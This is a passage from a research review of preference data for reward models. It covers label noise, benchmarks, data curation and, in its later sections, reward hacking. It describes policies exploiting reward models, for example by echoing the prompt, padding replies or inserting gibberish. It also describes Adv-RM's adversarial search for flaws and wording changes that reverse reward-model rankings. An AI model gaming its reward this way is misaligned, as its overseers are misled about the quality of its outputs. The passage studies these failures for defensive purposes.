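| Keep the label (t = 1) | 0.88, towards the recorded choice | Nothing, but errors have their full effect |
| Soft label (t = 0.9) | 0.78, towards the recorded choice | Very wide margins |
| Tie (t = 0.5) | 0.38, towards equal scores | The direction of the preference |
| Reversed label (t = 0) | 0.12, away from the recorded choice | The lesson, if the pair was a hard negative |
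| Drop the pair | None | The pair, right or wrong |
| Train on it last | 0.88, but later | Nothing, but errors remain |

A soft label of 0.9 gives little protection against a wrong label at this margin, because it shrinks the step only from 0.88 to 0.78. It has more effect on easy pairs. The loss is lowest at a margin of log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, so training stops pushing the margin wider beyond that point. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' results on the highest tenth of HH-RLHF, where soft labels kept the loss from falling to zero and improved validation accuracy.

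They also used soft labels for pairs with negative preference strength, combined with a loss that required wider margins for stronger preferences. Both this version and one that reversed the doubtful labels were steadier on the cleaned validation sets than ordinary training. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the resulting policies improved clearly on harmful prompts and less on ordinary requests for help.

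Dropping pairs can reduce a dataset's variety. In four of the five datasets that Djuhera and colleagues examined, an independent reward model scored the chosen response above the rejected one in only 70–80% of pairs. They built a new dataset from the pairs ranked this way, keeping only those with well-written prompts and high-scoring chosen responses. Information-seeking prompts made up 28.5% of the new dataset, compared with 48.6% of the largest original one, and reasoning prompts made up 5.8%, compared with 19.0%.

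A policy trained on this dataset followed instructions slightly less well than one trained on the largest original. Djuhera and colleagues then added about 20,000 pairs, including some with prompts of only average quality, to restore some of the missing tasks. For a Llama policy, the average score over 14 benchmarks rose from 54.2% to 56.0%. The extra pairs added both volume and variety, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more, but it shows that a strict filter can remove useful data.

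### When disagreement is information

All of these remedies treat a doubtful label as a possible mistake, but a three-to-two split among five people may be an accurate measure of opinion. A majority label sets t to 1, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. A soft label based on the votes sets t to 0.6, and the loss is lowest at a margin of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so the reward model learns a slight preference for the majority's choice. Five votes give only a rough estimate, though, and asking an AI judge five times doesn't supply five independent opinions.

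The votes alone don't show why people disagreed. In the earlier example of someone struggling with a loss, three people might strongly prefer a secular reply and two might strongly prefer a religious one. Five people who barely saw a difference could produce the same split and therefore the same soft label. Telling the two cases apart takes many judgements from each person, as in Community Alignment. Dropping the pair would leave the reward model with no information about either group.

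A three-to-two split among annotators on a factual question is usually a reason to check the answer. If three of five annotators prefer a confident response that names Sydney as Australia's capital to the correct answer, "Canberra", a soft label of 0.6 still trains the reward model to prefer Sydney. The developer needs to correct the label, which makes the pair a useful hard negative.

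## Do more and more varied pairs make a reward model more accurate?

Adding preference pairs makes a reward model more accurate if their labels are reliable, but helps little otherwise. The effect of variety is harder to isolate because datasets that differ in variety usually also differ in size and label quality. Nearly all the evidence on variety comes from benchmarks that test whether a reward model scores a better response above a worse one.

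### How benchmarks test accuracy

*RewardBench* (2024), the first benchmark made for reward models, has 2,985 pairs covering chat, reasoning and safety. Guessing would score 50%. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), some of these pairs compare correct code with a buggy version. In a hypothetical example, a function that should return the largest number in a list might start its running maximum at zero, so it fails when every number is negative.

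RM-Bench, from the same year, tests whether style can keep a reward model from detecting a small error. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) explains that the two responses in a pair may differ by a single word that makes one of them false. In another invented example, two responses to a question about when the Berlin Wall fell differ only in the year they give, 1989 or 1987. The benchmark includes plainer and more elaborate versions of each response. In easy pairs the correct response is more elaborate, in normal pairs the styles match, and in hard pairs the wrong response is more elaborate. A reward model that always preferred the more elaborate response would score 100% on the easy pairs and zero on the hard ones.

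*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test with four responses per prompt. In most of its six domains, one response is right and three are wrong, and the reward model must score the right one highest, so guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. Some items add an instruction such as "Answer without the letter u" to a user's question, and a program checks which responses obey it.

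Prompts in another domain, Ties, have several right answers. For the prompt "Name a color of the rainbow", a reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong one, without strongly favouring one correct colour. Suppose it gives red 3.0, green 2.8, violet 2.5 and brown 1.0. The model does well, because the correct colours are within 0.5 points of each other and the lowest is 1.5 points above brown. If violet scored 1.2, the ranking would still be right, but the correct colours would be spread over 1.8 points and the gap to brown would be only 0.2.

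The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of two older reward models and four versions of Skywork-Reward-V2. The figures come from the March 2026 revision of Liu and colleagues' paper.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench, all | RM-Bench, hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward Gemma 2 27B (older) | 94.3 | 67.6 | 42.1 | 75.3 |
| INF-ORM Llama 3.1 70B (older) | 95.1 | 75.4 | 54.0 | 76.5 |
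| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 85.2 | 74.4 | 54.8 | 61.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 93.7 | 82.6 | 70.1 | 78.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 96.4 | 92.8 | 86.5 | 84.1 |
| The same with extra reversed pairs | 97.8 | 96.0 | 93.5 | 86.5 |

The last row has the paper's highest scores on all three benchmarks. Liu and colleagues measured their own models, but Malik and colleagues report the same 84.1% for the Llama 3.1 8B version.

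RewardBench has become so easy that it no longer separates good reward models from better ones. The older Gemma model scores 94.3% on it but gets only 42.1% of RM-Bench's hard items right, which is worse than guessing. When Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models, gains on RewardBench from about 80% to over 90% did not consistently come with better scores on other benchmarks. Of the top 20 models, 16 shared the same base model or had very similar training data.

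Part of the drop from RewardBench to RewardBench 2 comes from the format. If a reward model ranks the correct response above each wrong one 94.3% of the time, and its errors are independent, it ranks the correct response above all three wrong ones only 84% of the time (0.943³). The older Gemma model scored 75.3%, so the newer items are probably harder as well.

### Skywork-Reward-V2

Liu and colleagues collected 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million for their main reward models. The collection is uneven. Over 95% of the pairs are in English, and coding questions and requests for information together make up about 73%. Role-play accounts for 0.37% and brainstorming for 0.16%. More than 99% of the pairs contain prompts or responses that a language model wrote.

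They worked in two stages. The first took fewer than a million pairs through eight rounds of labelling, starting from 80,000 pairs of their own. Fewer than 20 trained annotators verified a "gold" set, and language models labelled a larger "silver" set. In each round, the team did three things:

1. They trained a reward model on the silver pairs and tested it on the gold pairs.
2. For each gold pair, they retrieved similar pairs from the unverified pool, taking more when the reward model had done badly.
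3. They had several language models label the retrieved pairs, showing them similar gold pairs as examples.

The number of pairs to retrieve depends on p, the probability that the reward model gives to the verified choice:

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and k = 8(1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5.

If p is 0.3, the model has ranked the pair wrongly, and the rule retrieves eight similar pairs. If p is 0.6, the rule rounds 8 × 0.4 = 3.2 up and retrieves four. Even at p = 0.95 it retrieves one, so some of the search still covers subjects the model already handles well.

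This search avoids much of the trouble with mining negative margins, because a person has already verified the label on each gold pair that the reward model gets wrong. But it measures similarity by the conversation and a description of the task and the qualities a good response needs, without using the responses themselves. If the model had preferred the £84 answer to the earlier coat problem, the search might return other questions about percentages, but their wrong solutions could contain different mistakes. The model might already rank some of the returned pairs correctly.

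The second stage dealt with the remaining tens of millions of pairs, without further work by people. It used two reward models: the best one from the first stage, and a "gold" reward model trained only on pairs that people had verified. Two filters compared their rankings with the original labels:

- **Best reward model:** If it gave the recorded choice a probability above 0.5, the pair needed no new label. Otherwise language models judged the pair again, with gold pairs as examples.
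- **Gold reward model:** A pair stayed only if this model agreed with its original label and so did either the best reward model or the language models.

The filter can therefore keep a pair that the best reward model ranks wrongly, but only if the pair's label matches the judgments of both the gold model and the language models. It discards genuine hard negatives that the gold model ranks wrongly. The threshold of 0.5 keeps some pairs that the models rank correctly by only a small margin, so the remaining pairs aren't all easy.

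To check the filters, the team asked people to judge samples of the results. The judges agreed with 86% of the labels the filters had kept and 92% of the reversals. When two older reward models did the filtering, the figures were 71% and 60%. The training data for the experimental model in the last row of the table above included reversed pairs from the 14 million discarded ones.

### More labels or better ones?

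In an experiment on an early version of the collection with 16 million pairs, a model trained with 12 million uncurated pairs added did not outperform the model trained on the small starting set. The next table shows average benchmark scores from the first stage, in which each round added more pairs and reward models were trained on all the pairs accumulated up to that round.

| Training pairs | Start | Round 4 | Round 8 |
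|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels, no filtering | 70.0 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by a reward model and language models only | 71.0 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus pairs with reversed labels | 73.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

The third row scores higher than the first with fewer pairs, so quantity can't explain the difference. Better labels probably explain most of it, but the filtered data also has fewer ambiguous pairs, because the annotators gave priority to questions with objective answers and discarded pairs they could not decide.

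The result in the fourth row has more possible causes. Reversing a wrong label turns a harmful pair into a useful one, but it also adds pairs that the third row lacks. These may be unusually difficult, since whoever first labelled them chose the wrong response.

Liu and colleagues tested the steps separately in the first round. Labelling by language models alone added 0.1 points over the starting model, which could easily be chance, while human curation added 2.3 points. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples raised the score by 0.9 points over their unaided labels.

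The experiment behind that 0.9-point gain drew its candidate pairs at random, so the gain is not evidence in favour of hard pairs. The method uses the word "retrieval" for two searches, one for pairs in the reward model's weak spots and one for examples to show the labeller, and this experiment used only the second. Neither the main experiments nor the appendix compares pairs from the first search with the same number of random pairs, so the effect of that search is unknown.

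Human labels also varied in how much they helped. In another experiment, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and two responses raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had a description of the task and what to look for, and 3.2 when they had search engines, language models and detailed rules as well. Each condition used a different set of pairs, and reward models trained on those sets before the annotation had scored up to 0.6 points apart. That difference is large enough to explain the smallest gain but not the largest.

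An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on only about 290,000 pairs from the curated collection, or 1.8% of the 16 million, beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. This is good evidence that the quality of pairs matters more than their quantity, although the two models also differ in their starting point and training.

Training for more passes over the same pairs can sometimes help too. Malik and colleagues trained eight of their 18 best reward models for two passes instead of the usual one.

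### Which abilities improve with scale?

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the benefit of more pairs depends on what the reward model has to judge. They used votes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, instead of paying annotators. For each question, they drew two answers with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) and treated the one with more net votes as the chosen response. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million of these pairs, in one pass over the data.

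The Bradley-Terry loss was measured on three groups of tests. The adversarial tests contain attractive but flawed responses, including factual errors from RM-Bench and off-topic answers from OffsetBias. The objective tests have known answers in subjects such as code, maths and science. The subjective tests use preferences from people or GPT-4.

| Tests | 1.5B model | 7B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
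| Adversarial | Improves | Improves | Improves |
| Objective | No general improvement | Improves slightly on two tests and gets worse on some harder ones | Improves throughout |
| Subjective | No steady improvement | No steady improvement | No steady improvement |

Loss on the adversarial tests followed a power law, so each doubling of the data cut it by roughly the same percentage. With enough ordinary votes, the models learned to reject many of the flaws that other developers write into pairs on purpose, even though nobody wrote these training pairs to contain hard negatives.

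The results on length suggest that more data helps because it contains more pairs in which the chosen answer is shorter. Early in training, a model ranked 82% of pairs correctly when the chosen answer was longer, but only 57% when it was shorter. As training continued, accuracy stayed about the same on the first group and rose slowly on the second. Pairs with a shorter chosen answer have the same role here as the opposed pairs in the earlier correctness-and-length example.

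Larger models and more training both made the predictions depend less on length and formatting, which can look like a failure on subjective tests whose judges prefer long answers. When Wang and colleagues adjusted for style, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on most of these tests, but more data still did not steadily improve the results. They suspect that forum voters and the tests' judges differ in other preferences too, in which case more forum votes would not make the model's predictions match the judges' preferences.

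They then trained the models further on ordinary preference data. The table shows style-adjusted accuracy on the OffsetBias test, without and with the forum training.

| Later preference data | Approximate pairs | 7B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 78.9% → 86.6% | 83.1% → 89.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 81.7% → 82.9% | 87.3% → 88.1% |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 83.4% → 85.7% | 87.9% → 87.5% |

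The forum pairs helped most when the later dataset was small. Both models, when trained on the forum pairs and then on only 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs, beat their counterparts trained on 800,000 RLHFlow pairs alone. But those 7,000 pairs came from trained annotators with strict quality checks, so the comparison involves label quality as well as quantity.

*WorldPM* found steady gains from 15 million uncurated pairs, while *Skywork-Reward-V2* found none from 12 million. One likely reason for the difference is that *WorldPM*'s labels come from forum votes, which combine many people's judgements, while a label in the Skywork pool often comes from a single language model. The Skywork pool also combines datasets labelled by different criteria, and the Skywork experiment reports an average over several benchmarks, which can hide an improvement on one kind of test.

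### How much does variety add?

The simplest way to increase variety is to combine datasets. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on each of 39 popular open preference datasets and another on all of them together. The model trained on all the data averaged 68.9% across seven benchmarks, compared with 69.4% for the model trained on the best single dataset, a mixture that Ai2 had made for its Olmo 2 models. The model trained on HelpSteer3, which has only about 40,000 samples, reached 68.2%. Combining the datasets also combined their errors and conflicting standards, so the result doesn't show that variety is useless.

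Malik and colleagues got a better result by combining datasets more selectively. They trained reward models on Ai2's Tulu data, on an earlier Skywork dataset and on both. The Tulu data was better for factual accuracy, and the Skywork data for safety and staying on topic. Using both gave a higher average than either alone with every base model they tried. The different strengths suggest that variety helped, but the combined dataset also had more pairs. Testing variety alone would require combining half of each dataset to keep the total the same.

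Comparing HelpSteer2 with HelpSteer3 raises the same difficulty. In Liu and colleagues' test, HelpSteer3 scored 68.2% and HelpSteer2 63.6%. HelpSteer3 covers more languages and specialist subjects, but it also has several times as many pairs and used specialist annotators.

*WorldPM* includes a comparison that holds the number of pairs constant. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800,000 pairs from each of three websites, and also on pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics board alone.

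| Source of the pairs | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Arena votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 69.0% | 60.9% | 60.2% |
| Reddit | 77.0% | 60.7% | 55.1% |
| Stack Exchange | 84.4% | 72.5% | 62.8% |
| Its mathematics board only | 83.3% | 75.0% | 62.9% |

Preference pairs from Reddit and Quora cover a wide range of everyday subjects, but they gave worse results than pairs from a board devoted to mathematics. Reddit and Quora voters may reward jokes or popular opinions, while Stack Exchange voters more often reward correct answers. So label quality can matter more than variety of subjects.

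The mathematics board also did about as well as Stack Exchange as a whole, which suggests that variety in prompts added little. Variety in responses could still help. Thousands of people wrote the answers, and two answers to a maths question can differ in correctness, clarity, length and completeness. A dataset on one subject can therefore cover more kinds of difference between responses than a dataset on many subjects whose pairs always compare the same two models.

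In the earlier comparison by Melikidze and colleagues, random pairs from 30 models improved the reward model much more than pairs from the same two Qwen models, which fits this explanation. But the labeling method differed as well as the variety of responses. A language model judged the random pairs, while the Qwen pairs were labeled by assuming that the larger model's response was better.

### Strong preferences and hard pairs

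Variety can also mean a mixture of strong and weak preferences. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue for stronger, more uniform preferences instead. They score the responses in HH-RLHF with an initial reward model and keep the pairs with the largest score differences, regardless of which response scores higher.

Their argument starts from the fact that most pairs have only one label. If people would choose the first response with probability p, a single choice treats that probability as 1. For a margin m, the loss with the single label differs from the loss with the true probability by

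(1 − p) · m.

Lin and colleagues square the difference in loss, (1 − p)m, where m is the margin, and average it over the pairs. They conclude that stronger, more uniform preferences reduce the error. But they average (1 − p)² and m² separately and then multiply the results, as if the two were unrelated. In their method p is σ(m), so 1 − p falls as m rises. The difference in loss is 0 at a margin of 0, about 0.28 at 1.3 and about 0.07 at 4, so near ties have almost no error by this measure.

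The gradients support their advice better. The pull from a single label differs from the correct pull by 1 − p. That difference is 0.5 when the margin is 0, as with the two equally good poems earlier, but only about 0.02 when the margin is 4.

Their experiments used three base models with 3 or 7 billion parameters and compared filtered data with random samples of the same size. Reward models trained on either kind of data ranked about the same share of test pairs correctly. The filtered data did raise what Lin and colleagues call calibrated accuracy, which they calculate from σ(m) on the test pairs. But this measure can rise without an improvement in ranking. Suppose a reward model ranks 70% of pairs correctly and every margin is 1 or −1. The average of σ(m) is 0.59. If all the margins triple, the average rises to 0.68, although the model makes the same mistakes.

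Policies trained with reward models built on the filtered data did improve. With Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 preferred the policy's responses to the dataset's chosen responses 89.8% of the time after filtering, compared with 80.1% for the full data and 80.5% for the best random sample. These are the best results from several sample sizes, so they are somewhat optimistic, but the other two base models also improved.

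The improvement may come from better labels. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 of the pairs 12 times each. GPT-4 agreed with fewer than half of the original labels among the 20% of pairs with the smallest differences, and with 83% among the 20% with the largest. The filter therefore removes many wrong labels along with the weak preferences. It also raises the average strength of preference while reducing its variation, so the study can't show that uniformity itself helps. A better test would first verify the labels, then compare datasets with the same average strength but different amounts of variation.

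The benchmarks provide little separate evidence on hard pairs. Training on the OffsetBias pairs alone gave an average of 57.9% in Liu and colleagues' test of 39 datasets, well below the averages for most general datasets. But OffsetBias is small, covers only a few deliberate kinds of error, and was meant only as a supplement. The strong Skywork results aren't clear evidence on hard pairs either, because the second stage mostly kept pairs that existing reward models already ranked in the same order as their labels.

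### Overlap between training and test data

A reward model can score well on a benchmark because its training data contains material from the test. To reduce this risk, Liu and colleagues removed every training pair that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt. They later searched the prompts and both responses for shared runs of 5 to 13 words, used a language model to set aside common phrases, and found no real overlap among the new matches.

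This kind of search finds copied text but not copied methods. OffsetBias adapted its method for producing off-topic responses from LLMBar, which supplies many of RewardBench's harder chat pairs. RewardBench 2 used a similar method to make its Focus items, which test whether a response stays on topic. The Llama 3.1 8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scores 98.4% on Focus but about 66% on judging whether responses follow instructions such as avoiding the letter u. Focus may be easier, but training data also now contains many pairs that resemble its items.

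Training and test labels can also come from the same people or website. The Arena column in the table of forum results comes from a benchmark of 16,000 votes on the chatbot comparison site. Two of the 39 open datasets also consist of Arena votes, and the reward models trained on them took the top two places on this benchmark, with 69.4% and 67.1%. Across all seven benchmarks, they averaged only 61.7% and 62.5%. These models had learned what Arena voters like, which was of limited use on the other tests.

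RewardBench 2 reduces the problem by using mostly unreleased prompts. Malik and colleagues compared reward models' scores on it with their scores on the original RewardBench. The two sets of scores agreed less closely for other developers' models than for models the team had trained itself. The team sees this as a possible sign that some developers had tuned their models to the older benchmark.

Liu and colleagues also tested their models on private preference data held out from training. The Llama 3.1 8B version matched the human choice 81.2% of the time, and GPT-4o 74.3%. Test items copied into the training data are unlikely to explain this result, but the same team assembled both the training data and the test, so the model may have an advantage in matching the team's standards.

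## Does better preference data stop reward hacking?

The benchmarks in the last section test reward models on existing responses, so the direct way to test for reward hacking is to train a policy and see how its responses change.

### The standard test

Researchers optimise a policy against the reward model and track the reward-model score and the gold reward. If both rise, the policy is improving. If the score keeps rising while the gold reward falls, the policy is hacking the reward model.

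*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) set the design for these experiments, and later studies still use it. Having people judge the responses at every stage would have cost too much, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. The team trained smaller reward models on 90% of those pairs, optimised policies against them by best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the large model. All of these were GPT-3 models, which are small and weak by current standards.

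The gold reward rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold reward followed

best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-N gain is 0.8 at a distance of 1, peaks at 1.25 at a distance of 2.5, and returns to zero at 5. The team chose the best-of-N formula using data with N up to 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their gold reward peaked later and higher.

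No label in this experiment was wrong, because the model that defined quality also chose every label. The policies hacked their reward models anyway.

Gao and colleagues explain why random error alone would not produce the fall. Suppose a reward model's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed around zero. The expected quality of a response that scores s is then

s · V_quality / (V_quality + V_noise),

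where the V terms are variances. If the two variances are equal, a response scoring 2 has an expected quality of 1, and a response scoring 4 has an expected quality of 2. The noise wastes half of the apparent gain, but a higher score still means a better response. They attribute most of the fall to responses unlike any in the training data. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, for instance, the reward model may go on rewarding length well past the point where it helps. This is a failure of coverage, and cleaner labels on the same pairs would not fix it.

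### What more data buys

In the same experiments, more preference pairs gave higher gold rewards and less hacking. Below about 2,000 pairs, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same data made no difference to the gold reward, but training once on four times as much data raised it substantially. The team found no simple formula linking α and β to the number of pairs.

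In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and used a gold reward model with 70 billion. They varied the number of preference pairs, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-N reached, with N up to 8,192. This peak grew roughly as √(log M).

That is very slow growth. Going from 600 pairs to 300,000 raises √(log M) from 2.53 to 3.55. Another increase of the same size would take about 1.2 billion pairs. It is more certain that the growth is slow than that it follows this exact formula. Log M fitted the smallest model's results almost equally well, but growth in proportion to M fitted badly for every model. The trend also held when the team added enough random noise to change a third of the labels.

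A simple argument explains the pattern. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the labels reveal nothing about any others. If a fraction p of those responses is relevant to a given prompt, the policy can at best pick the top one of about 2pM. When quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of m random draws is at most about σ√(2 log m) above the average. Limiting the policy's KL divergence to K restricts the gain in a similar way, so Aouad and colleagues get

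gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Letting the policy drift further than about log(pM) gains nothing in this model and gives it more room to exploit errors.

The theorem assumes that whoever picks the pairs knows nothing about the quality of the responses. The experiments fit that assumption because one model wrote all the responses and the dataset grew by adding prompts. So the slow growth applies to collecting more of the same kind of pair, and does not limit what a developer could gain by searching for the reward model's mistakes.

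### How accuracy misses an exploit

A reward model's accuracy is an average over many pairs, but a policy can hack the reward with just one kind of response that the reward model overrates. As an invented example, suppose one in 1,000 of the starting policy's responses is of a bad kind that the reward model scores 4 points above everything else. If a test paired the policy's responses at random, only about 0.2% of pairs would include one bad response and one ordinary one. Getting all of those pairs wrong would lower the reward model's accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points, or about six pairs in a test of 3,000.

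Optimisation makes bad responses that the reward model scores highly more common in the output. The chance that at least one sample is bad is 1.6% with best-of-16 and 63% with best-of-1,000, and best-of-n selects the bad one whenever it appears. In reinforcement learning with a drift penalty weight of β = 0.5, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of a bad response by e^8, or about 3,000, so bad responses would make up about 75% of its output. Conversely, a reward model can lose accuracy by misordering pairs of good responses, which hardly affects the policy.

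Changes in wording can make current reward models reverse a correct ranking. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested two versions of Skywork-Reward-V2 that scored 87% and 83% on RewardBench 2 in the paper's own runs. It started with pairs that the models ranked correctly, then reworded both responses, or added a short phrase to each, until the ranking reversed. In one pair, the correct answer says that the Declaration of Independence was signed on August 2, 1776, and the wrong one says July 4. Adding a warning that the correct answer "may be harmful or misleading" and a note that the wrong one "is helpful and safe" reversed the ranking.

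The paper analyses only successful reversals, so its results don't show how common the weakness is. Some readers might also mark down a correct answer that includes a false warning. The study trained no policies, so it doesn't show whether a policy would find a weakness that can be found by deliberate search.

### Benchmark scores and trained policies

Studies that trained policies with reward models found that benchmark scores did not reliably predict the results. In 2024, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reported that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF. The small score differences between these models may have reflected tuning to the benchmark more than better judgement.

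Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 partly to fix this. A reward model's score on the benchmark correlates strongly with its performance in best-of-N sampling. This makes sense because choosing the best of four existing responses is almost the same task as choosing the best of N samples. For policies trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, they describe the benchmark only as a helpful signal. PPO changes the policy during training, so the reward model has to judge responses that the benchmark could not have included.

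They also found that the best reward model depends on the policy. If the two come from different lineages (families of models that share an ancestor), the trained policy can turn out much worse, even if the reward model has a top score. A developer who downloads the top-scoring reward model may therefore get a worse policy than one who trains a lower-scoring reward model from the policy's own family.

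### Adv-RM: a policy that looks for mistakes

A developer could train a policy to find the reward model's mistakes before the policy trained with RLHF does. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents such a method, Adv-RM, developed at NVIDIA. It searches for responses that the target reward model scores highly but a second reward model scores very low.

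The adversarial policy learns by reinforcement learning, like any other policy, but its reward is

R₁ − λR₂, provided that R₁ > T.

R₁ is the target's score and R₂ is the second model's, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. T is the target's average score for the starting model's responses to the same prompt. Any response that scores below T incurs a large fixed penalty. The team tried values of λ between 8 and 12. The table shows the rewards for three invented responses with λ = 10 and T = 0.

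| Response | R₁ | R₂ | Adversarial policy's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models like it | 2.0 | 1.8 | −16 |
| Both models dislike it | −1.5 | −2.0 | The fixed penalty applies |
| Only the target likes it | 1.0 | −2.0 | 21 |

The formula's unequal weights and its threshold both matter. In one test, 93% of the responses found this way were exploits by a strict standard. With equal weights on the two reward models, the figure fell to 16%. Without the threshold, it fell to zero, presumably because the policy could earn a high reward by writing responses that both models disliked.

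The method keeps a response only if the target scores it above T and the two models disagree on it by at least 1.96 standard deviations more than they do on the starting model's ordinary responses. Each response it keeps becomes the rejected response in a new pair. The chosen response is an ordinary one from the starting model that the target scores above average. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked it in the same way. The attack stopped working after two rounds.

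Nobody labels these pairs, so the method depends on the assumption that a response is bad if the second reward model scores it very low. Bukharin and colleagues tested this assumption by attacking three well-known reward models and having judges compare the adversarial responses with ordinary ones. The table shows how often the target model scored the adversarial response higher while the judge preferred the ordinary one.

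| Reward model under attack | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The human judges saw only 50 pairs for each method, but the assumption looks mostly right. Many of the responses were clearly bad. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the 70B model favored long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B model favored text without punctuation. The Skywork model scores 94.3% on RewardBench, so this is also good evidence that a reward model can have high accuracy and still make gross errors.

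In about a fifth of cases for the other two models, people did not prefer the ordinary response. Training on such pairs without checking them would add some wrong or ambiguous labels. Llama 405B's low figure for the 70B model may mean that more labels were doubtful, or that the adversarial responses fooled the judge too, as Bukharin and colleagues suggest.

They then trained policies against the new reward models. In one setting, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied both the preference labels and the gold reward. In the other, the preference data came from people. Two language models and a separate reward model then judged the policy's responses to 128 held-out prompts. In both settings, the policy and the reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B.

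With ordinary reward models, policies peaked after about 50 steps in the first setting and 80 in the second. With Adv-RM, the gold reward in the first setting showed little sign of hacking and peaked slightly higher. In the second setting, the policy kept improving for two to three times as many steps, which the paper's introduction rounds up to three. Adv-RM therefore helped mainly by letting training run safely for longer, rather than by improving the policy's best performance.

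RRM, which takes rejected responses from other prompts, performed strongly in these tests, but training with Adv-RM was steadier. This suggests that searching for responses the reward model overrates has a benefit that using irrelevant responses does not. The two methods produce different pairs, so a developer could use both.

Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the pairs were too alike and the reward model overfitted to them. That fits the earlier arguments about coverage, since a thousand responses without punctuation all differ from good ones in much the same way. Two rounds of the method took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

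### Dynalize: retraining on known exploits

Baldo and colleagues ran a test in October 2026 with a less encouraging result. Their own method, Dynalize, leaves the reward model alone and penalises exploits as the policy discovers them. Every five steps, a language model looks for bad habits in the responses that the reward model favours and writes penalties for them. A second language model checks every new response against the active penalties, and the policy's reward becomes

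reward-model score − 0.5 × (number of penalties triggered).

A response that scores 1.4 but triggers three penalties gets a reward of −0.1.

In one of the two tasks, the model replied to patients as a counsellor. The reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences, and the gold reward was MindEval, a benchmark that rates whole simulated conversations from 1 to 6. With the reward model alone, the MindEval score rose to 3.69 but then fell, averaging 3.39 over the last 50 of 200 steps, while the reward-model score kept climbing. By the end, about 60% of replies began with "Okay". The Dynalize run found 20 habits to penalise, including asking several questions at once, restating what the patient had just said, and explaining techniques nobody had asked about.

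These 20 penalties gave the team exactly what a developer would want for repairing the reward model, a list of its known weaknesses and thousands of responses that showed them. They built new pairs in three steps:

1. Collect at least eight responses to each prompt from the training run.
2. As the chosen response, take one that triggers no penalty and that the old reward model scores above the 75th percentile.
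3. As the rejected response, take one to the same prompt that triggers at least one penalty.

This gave about 15,000 pairs, which they added to the original 30,000 or so before training a new reward model. Its accuracy on the test set was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the old one. When they trained a policy against the new model, MindEval again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising.

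Running Dynalize with the new reward model turned up 15 habits, which Baldo and colleagues call mostly different from the first 20. Some are new, such as praising the patient's observations as "really useful". But both lists include asking several questions at once, restating the patient's words, and over-explaining the clinical reasons for a suggestion, so the new pairs did not fully remove even the weaknesses they targeted.

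However, two entries on the second list describe new faults. The policy had started to write generic sign-offs and replies that were too short, such as "Night." Many of the original penalties were for padding, so most of the padded replies in the new pairs were probably rejected ones. The reward model may therefore have learned to favour brevity, much as too many OffsetBias pairs can create the opposite bias. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. The lists also depend on what one language model identified, and two runs against the same reward model might have produced somewhat different lists.

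### Why the results differ

The two experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether training a reward model on its mistakes fixes it, and they also differ in almost every other respect.

| | Adv-RM | Dynalize retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Task | General requests | Counselling |
| Policy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 35B |
| Source of rejected responses | A policy trained to find disagreement between reward models | Ordinary training, after a language model identified bad habits |
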